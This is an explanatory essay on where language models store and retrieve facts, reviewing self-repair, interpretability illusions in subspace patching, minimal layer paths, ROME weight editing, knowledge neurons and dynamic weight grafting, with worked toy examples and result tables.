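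McGrath and colleagues describe the whole 70 per cent as the work of backup components, but part of it comes from MLP layers that suppress the answer less. At layer 23, these MLP layers account for almost all of the response. A layer can suppress the answer less without having access to the fact, so compensation is not evidence that the model can retrieve the fact from a second place. They also intervened only at the final position, so they did not test whether MLP layers at the subject's position can replace one another.

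The researchers who mapped the circuit for the task about Mary and John suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the only cause, because Chinchilla's developers did not use it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour models that can cope with the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that models compensate for the loss of single attention heads as well as whole layers, and that they do so on text like that used in pretraining as well as on factual prompts. It describes the process as imperfect and noisy.

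### Creating a route with a single direction

Replacing a whole layer can hide finer structure, so experimenters also patch single directions, often ones found by distributed alignment search (DAS). Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

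$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but never affects the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

For a single direction $v$ of length one, the formula for a DAS patch reduces to

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose $x = 1$ in the run being patched, $x = 5$ in the run that supplies the patch, and $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two hidden states are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. The patch adds $(2,2,0)$ to the first, which gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

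The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch activated the second unit because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second unit's direction dormant. Patching either direction alone would leave the output at 1.

Replacing the first two units completely gives $(5,0,1)$, which also leaves the output at 1. The runs differ by $(4,0)$ in these two units, which is the sum of $(2,2)$, the change along $v$, and $(2,-2)$. The first change raises the output by 4 and the second lowers it by 4. A complete patch copies both, so their effects cancel, while the patch along $v$ copies only the first.

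MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, the first matrix of an MLP layer produces 3,072 hidden activations, and the second turns them into an output of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the output, but activations along them may differ between prompts. The residual stream can carry the relevant information past the MLP layer, as the third unit does in the small network.

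### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the task about Mary and John, where GPT-2 small has to track which name comes first. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal scores on average.

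| What the patch replaces | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

For the MLP layer, the disconnected part is whatever the second matrix discards. In the residual stream, every part is read by at least one later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that the three name mover heads don't read.

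The direction in the residual stream works almost as well without that part, and patching the whole stream has a similar effect. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without it, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the original answer. The researchers tested both directions on names and sentence templates that they had not used to find the directions. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, which contain nothing the model has learned about names.

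To study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, researchers used pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They learned a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer and patched along it from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt. The patch often changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the layer's output. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation barely changed the logit difference between the two answers.

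The layer may still play a part in recall even though patching all of it has a weak effect. Several MLP layers may contribute to recalling a fact, and single-layer patches also had negligible effects in the original causal tracing experiments. The suspicious result is that patching one direction within a layer can affect the answer more than patching the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues also connect such directions to edits of a model's weights, which is relevant to where facts are stored.

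### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the results as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also object to the test, the metric and the experiment on facts.

Their objection to the test uses the same small network. The third unit actually carries the input, so its direction, $(0,0,1)$, should pass. This direction is the sum of a part that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching along only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction loses 80 per cent of its effect and would count as an illusion.

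This figure results from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. When it is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5 again. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation doesn't support this.

Even with rescaling, the small network cannot show whether the test separates true directions from illusory ones, because the illusory direction also passes. The network has only one output, so the connected parts of all directions that affect it differ only in length and sign. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the connected parts of two directions can differ in other ways too.

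The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent but changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues treat such a low rate as a failure to find anything. They object to the metric because a fall in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent can halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components of a model often contribute to the same signal, and that three components of this strength would change the answer. A patch that almost never changes the answer is weak evidence that the model depends on that direction, but it can still reveal a partial effect.

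This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on facts, where the patches often did change the answer. For that experiment, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test by producing "Rome" for one prompt, and would probably fail for any other city. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many facts and testing on different ones.

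The criticism is fair, so we can't treat these directions as evidence of a general code for cities. But it also supports the warning that a changed answer doesn't by itself show where a model recalls a fact. Overfitting cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Makelov's team did test their directions for name order on new names and templates.

Whether MLP layer 8 represents the order of the names is partly a question of definition. One could say that it does, in two directions whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, and that the distinction between true and illusory directions in their small network depends on the choice of coordinates. They consider exact cancellation unlikely, especially since their argument predicts such directions in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. The result with random weights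 supports their view more strongly, because training cannot have created a representation in those weights.

The two teams largely agree on the practical question. Wu and colleagues ran their own search for the order of the names. Pat
ches to the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for patches to the MLP activations. Wu and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers carry hardly any of this information and that attention in layer 8 supplies most of it.

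Before drawing conclusions from a direction, an experimenter can therefore compare the effects of patching the direction itself, the direction without its disconnected part, and the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything computed at a token position passes through it and so cannot bypass the patch.

### Finding the layers a fact needs

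A model may also have several routes that can each produce the answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for such routes at the subject's position. For each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts with a single-token answer that the model predicted correctly. They then searched for a minimal path, meaning a set of layers that is enough to process the subject and from which no layer can be removed without losing the answer.

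The search uses two operations, locking and isolating. Locking copies the subject's representation after a chosen layer into all later layers, so they don't process the subject further. If the model still answers correctly, it had finished the necessary processing at the subject's position by the chosen layer. Isolating lets only a chosen set of layers process the clean subject. Each layer in the set receives the output of the previous one in the set, and the layers in between receive activations from a run with the subject swapped.

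In their example, the clean prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the contrast prompt asks about Bill Gates.

1. Locking the subject after layer 9 still gives "German", so the path needs to go no further than layer 9.
2. The search feeds the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer. Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", the answer for Gates, but jumping to layer 4 gives "German". Layer 4 joins the path.
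3. From the output of layer 4, the furthest jump that still gives "German" leads to layer 8, which also joins the path.

The search continues until locking the latest layer on the path gives the right answer. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues dropped the limit set by the first step and allowed jumps into any layer up to the last. They found a different path for 80.1 per cent of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen.

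The table gives the averages for the original and alternative paths. Path lengths include the embedding as one step. The last two rows come from the control without contrast activations in the skipped layers.

| | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, original | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
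| Path length in the control | 5.88 | 8.99 | 7.92 | 10.69 |
| Layer where the path ends in the control | 4.65 | 17.73 | 8.02 | 20.87 |

Most facts therefore need several layers of processing at the subject, and this processing can end early, which agrees with earlier work on subject enrichment. The claim that paths skip layers holds better for Qwen than for LLaMA. In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of the original paths skip at least one layer before they end, compared with 33.1 per cent in LLaMA. The average LLaMA path skips only 0.7 layers.

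The control separates how much processing a fact needs from where that processing happens. Path lengths hardly changed without the contrast activations, but the alternative paths ended about four layers later in LLaMA and three later in Qwen. The original paths ended in almost the same place in both versions, but the search imposed the same limit on them each time, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

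### More than one representation

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the representation at the end of a path is enough to produce the answer. When they replaced it with the contrast subject's representation from that point on, the model lost the correct answer in more than 99 per cent of cases for the original paths. But when they kept only this final representation and used the contrast subject in all earlier layers, LLaMA still failed to give the correct answer in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 per cent.

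The model needs the final representation and often also what attention heads copied from the subject in earlier layers. A late patch at one position contains all the earlier clean processing at that position, but it cannot replace information that has already moved to other positions. In about half of LLaMA's original paths and 63.8 per cent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass clean information on to later positions.

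Around 15 per cent of all paths needed this as early as the first layer, which surprised the researchers because the model should not yet have computed the attribute there. Surface cues might explain some of these cases. For example, a motorcycle's name may contain "Honda", which is available to the first layer, and the researchers didn't exclude such names when selecting prompts.

For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the original path to the end of the alternative one created at least one new path that produced the correct answer. The layers of different paths don't always correspond one-to-one, since several layers in one path may do what a single layer does in another.

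The search was greedy and tried only two limits for where a path could end, so it probably missed many other workable paths. But the model may actually use far fewer paths than could work. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the deeper layers process the subject this way in an ordinary run, and that the alternative paths may be "degenerate remnants of the training process".

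Another reason for caution is that the search builds these paths by skipping layers, an average of 6.46 in LLaMA, so some layers receive a representation from much earlier in the network than they normally would. A layer may be able to produce the right result from such an input but have no such work left to do in a normal run, when the earlier layers have already processed the subject.

The alternative paths also differ from the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed in Chinchilla, where the experimenters replaced one layer and later layers reacted without further intervention. In the search for alternative paths, the experimenters chose the input of every layer at the subject up to the end of the path. One could test whether these paths act as backups by disrupting a layer on the original path, leaving all later layers free to respond, and checking whether the layers on the alternative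 path contribute more to the answer.

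## Does the place where a fact is retrieved tell where it is stored?

Patching cannot test whether a fact is stored in the layers where it is retrieved. Suppose that restoring the outputs of the middle MLP layers at "Needle" brings back the answer "Seattle". This shows that the answer depends on something in those outputs, but that information may not come from the layers' own weights. An MLP layer computes its output from the residual stream, so it may only be passing on or reshaping what earlier layers added. A more direct check is to change the weights, which patching leaves untouched, and see whether the recalled fact changes.

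### Editing a layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues made this check with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as an associative memory, in which one vector (the key) retrieves another (the value). If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values, then $WK \approx V$. These keys and values are different from those in attention heads.

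To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes one layer in three steps.

1. The key $k_*$ identifies the subject. The researchers run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the activations that enter $W$ at the last subject token.
2. The value $v_*$ encodes the new fact. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
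3. A single update then writes the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other subject's key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, $\hat{W}$ has the smallest squared error on the existing pairs. The update has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

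The table gives results, as percentages, for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. The first two columns of figures show how often the model preferred the new, false object. The last column shows how often it still preferred the true object for neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
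| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, either changed the model's answers about related subjects or failed to change its answers to paraphrased prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

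The experiment more relevant to storage varied which layer and token were edited. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

The success of the edits is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. The formula makes the layer return $v_*$ for $k_*$ whatever $W$ contained before, so it would work just as well on a matrix of random numbers. A successful edit shows that the layer can hold a fact, but the original could still be stored elsewhere. The match between the best layers for tracing and for editing is better evidence, but it is a match between averages. Middle layers could be good places to edit for reasons unrelated to where any particular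 fact is stored.

### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the match one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each with a noised subject, restoring five MLP layers at once. For each layer they kept the largest effect at any token, as a share of the lost probability. They then edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main measure of success was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

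$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

In GPT-J, edits were generally no more successful at layers with larger tracing effects, though they should be if tracing finds where a model stores a fact and editing works by overwriting what is there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. ROME also changed many facts whose tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that it and a related method usually edit.

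Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in the rewrite score each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and the two together only 94.8 per cent.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the result doesn't depend on this ceiling. When the team scored edits on paraphrases instead, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent.

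Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues checked these separately because, if a fact is spread widely, any edit might hit part of the right place. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset of questions, and when the team located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

They then asked whether inserting a false fact was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, since knowing where a fact is might help more with, for example, erasing it. They tried four other tasks and used four editing methods on each: ROME, a version of ROME that spreads the change over five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last column shows how many more percentage points of variance are explained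 when tracing effects are added to the choice of layer, for the method with the largest improvement.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
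| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although the subject is noised | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use but closely resembles the conditions of causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which activations carry information about a fact, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will best alter the output. They still consider tracing informative because it drew attention to MLP layers at the last subject token. To explain why edits work in other layers, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

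Given their data, tracing may find the right layers while editing can bypass them, or tracing may not find where facts are stored at all. Either way, a successful edit no longer confirms a location found by tracing. It is less clear whether a better tracing method would predict which edits succeed, because the team traced with noise rather than subject swaps, and noise changes which layers look important.

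### How an edit can bypass the original fact

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the dormant routes described earlier. They show that a patch along a single direction in an MLP layer's hidden activations has roughly the same effect as a certain rank-one edit of the layer's weights.

A ROME edit can reproduce the effect of an activation patch. Let $k$ be the layer's hidden activation for the Eiffel Tower and $k_{\text{patched}}$ the same activation after a patch that makes the model answer "Rome". If $k_* = k$ and $v_* = Wk_{\text{patched}}$ in the ROME formula, the edited layer gives the same output for $k$ as the unedited layer gives for $k_{\text{patched}}$. So if a patch can produce "Rome" through a dormant route, an edit can too.

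In the three-unit network from the earlier example, we can treat the first two units as the hidden activations of an MLP layer and the third as the residual stream that passes around the layer. The hidden activation is $(x, 0)$ and the second matrix is $W = (0, 2)$, so the layer adds 0 to the output for every input. When $x = 1$, the output is 1, and all of it comes from the residual stream.

Now suppose an experimenter wants the output to be 5, which requires the layer to add 4. With $k_* = (1, 0)$, $v_* = 4$ and, for simplicity, the identity matrix in place of $C$, the formula gives

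$$\hat{W} = (0, 2) + 4\,(1, 0) = (4, 2)$$

The layer now adds 4 and the output is 5. The edit succeeded in a layer that had contributed nothing to the original answer, and the original information is still in the residual stream.

This shows how ROME could work at layers that don't hold the fact, as Hase and colleagues observed, but it doesn't establish that edits in GPT-J usually work this way. Wu and colleagues' objection to fitting each direction to a single pair of facts matters less here, because ROME also fits its value vector to a single fact.

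*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests a different reason for the mismatch. If a subject's representation has to pass through several layers before the model can supply the attribute, an edit may succeed by changing one of those steps, wherever the knowledge is stored. An experimenter could test this by checking whether edits to each fact work better at layers on its minimal path than at layers the path skips. ROME's high scores at nearly every layer of GPT-J suggest that the difference would be small, at least for the edited prompt itself.

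### Do single neurons hold facts?

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed a more specific account of storage, in which a few MLP neurons, usually two to five, express a given fact. They called these knowledge neurons and identified them from gradients, by measuring how strongly each neuron's activation affects the probability of the answer. Suppressing these neurons made the correct answer less likely.

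*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. It traced BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural. Grammatical information was as concentrated as factual information, and in the same upper layers. When the team switched off the plural neuron, plural words such as "these" and "several" became less likely, but so did "scattered", which has no grammatical number but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

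Switching off these neurons changed the model's probabilities but overturned at most 5.2 per cent of its grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Even if a neuron contributes to an answer, the rest of the network usually determines it.

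These results are strong evidence against storage in a few neurons, but weaker evidence against ROME's account, which treats the whole matrix as the memory rather than assigning facts to separate neurons. Niu and colleagues therefore also tested ROME, on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The edits succeeded in at least 96 per cent of cases. But after an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but a dentist for "tooth pain". Across the test sets, the models scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited prompts.

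The failure on reversed statements is weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Models that learn "A is B" through ordinary training often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction needs its own edit. The synonym test is stronger evidence. If ROME had changed what the model knows about treating teeth, the model should not go back to answering "dentist" when the prompt uses a different word for the same complaint. The edit seems to attach an answer to particular words.

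Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. A model could store all its information about Canada's capital as several such patterns, one for each way of asking, and an experimenter could still look for the weights that hold them.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of one model, before and after it learns new facts. They run the original model but use the fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen token positions. For component $c$ at position $t$, the weights are

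$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where the experimenter sets each switch $\gamma_c(t)$. Unlike a patch, a graft leaves the incoming activation in place and changes only what the component does with it. If the graft is enough to produce a new fact, the component's weights must have changed in a way that matters for that fact.

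The team used Llama3 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B, according to Nief's summary of the work. They used articles and questions written from templates to teach each model about 1,000 invented facts on which actors appear together in which film. One dataset had real actors in invented films, another invented both, and a third shuffled the casts of real films so that the new facts contradicted any real ones the models had already learned. The models then completed sentences such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most probable tokens.

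| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and final position | Nearly as many as in the fine-tuned model |
| First actor's name only | Many in some cases, few in others |
| Final position only | Many in some cases, especially in Gemma and Llama3 |
| Every position except these two | Almost none |

The models can therefore recall a new fact in two ways. They can add it to the representation of the actor, as in the enrichment that Geva's team described, or retrieve it at the final position from a representation that doesn't contain it. At least one of these is necessary, and together they are nearly sufficient. Models differ in how much they rely on each. When only the final position kept its original weights, GPT-2 XL still did well, but the other three models gave almost no correct answers.

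Grafting every weight at one position shows when the model uses the new information, but not which weights contain it, because a transformer applies the same layers at every position. To find the components, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to separate learning the task from learning the facts. They trained a task model on each pair of actors in only one order and a relation model on both orders. The task model learned how such sentences work, but not the pairs in the order needed for the test.

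They then moved components from the relation model into the task model at the final position. Moving just the MLP layers and the attention output matrices, which turn what the heads have read into an update to the residual stream, recovered nearly as much as moving all of the attention and MLP weights. In Gemma and Llama3, the last quarter of the layers accounted for most of this recovery. Nief reports that leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29 per cent in Gemma and 41 per cent in Llama3. To build up the same ability from the original model, the team also needed attention weights trained on the task, at both the first actor's name and the final position.

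For these facts, the MLP layers that matter include late ones acting at the end of the prompt, whereas ROME edits middle layers at the subject. Attention weights also matter. These results address storage more directly than an edit does, because the experimenter doesn't choose where the new fact goes. Fine-tuning can change any weight, and the grafts show which changes are enough to produce the answer.

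But these facts were newly taught, and for a fact from pretraining, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, there is no matching model that differs only in not having learned it. Fine-tuning may also store facts in different places than pretraining does, since it starts with a model that can already recall facts and repeats a narrow set of sentences. The results were similar when the new facts contradicted real casts, and a test with Wikipedia articles on twenty recent films showed a weaker version of the same pattern, but neither test shows where facts from pretraining are stored. A grafted model also combines parts that were never trained together, and it sometimes gives most of the probability to words such as "the".

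An experimenter could try the same method on two copies of a model saved during pretraining, one from before it could answer a question and one from after. The copies would also differ in many other ways, so it would be harder to attribute a successful graft to the fact itself.

### What would count as finding a stored fact?

Causal tracing and the average success of edits support Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts, but the fact-by-fact comparison does not. Removing facts would test the hypothesis better than inserting more of them. If removing a small part of one middle layer made GPT-J fail to give the Space Needle's location under every wording of the prompt, while leaving other facts intact, it would be hard to argue that the fact was stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues' erasure task is a weaker test because it only required the answer to become less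 likely, and an edit can achieve that by suppressing the output while leaving the stored fact intact.

Hochman and colleagues argue instead that models distribute facts over many layers, and they call the idea that specific MLP layers store them "simplistic and misleading". Their path experiments, described earlier, show that the model usually needs several layers to process the subject. But a layer may be necessary without storing any part of the fact, because it may assemble the subject's name or put the answer into a form that attention heads can use.

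Removal could also distinguish two versions of this view. If each layer holds a different part of the fact, damaging any one of them should destroy it. If several layers hold complete copies, damaging one should have little effect, and the fact should disappear only when all of them are damaged. The experimenter would also have to rule out compensation by later layers, which was seen in Chinchilla and doesn't require a second copy.

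A more sceptical position is that "where is the fact stored?" has no single answer, because "stored" could mean the weights that changed when the model learned the fact, the weights it cannot lose without forgetting it, or the weights that are easiest to edit. Hase and colleagues don't reject the idea of storage, but their advice to define the question precisely before using one method to validate another lends some support to this position. Niu and colleagues go further and object to describing the network's contents as knowledge at all.

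One could test the sceptical view by teaching a model a set of facts and then applying grafting, removal and editing to those facts. If all three methods identified the same weights for each fact, "storage" would be a useful term for the result, and one could then check whether patching with subject swaps also points to that location. If the methods still identified different weights even when each worked reliably, it would be better to report the three results separately than to call any of them the location of the fact.
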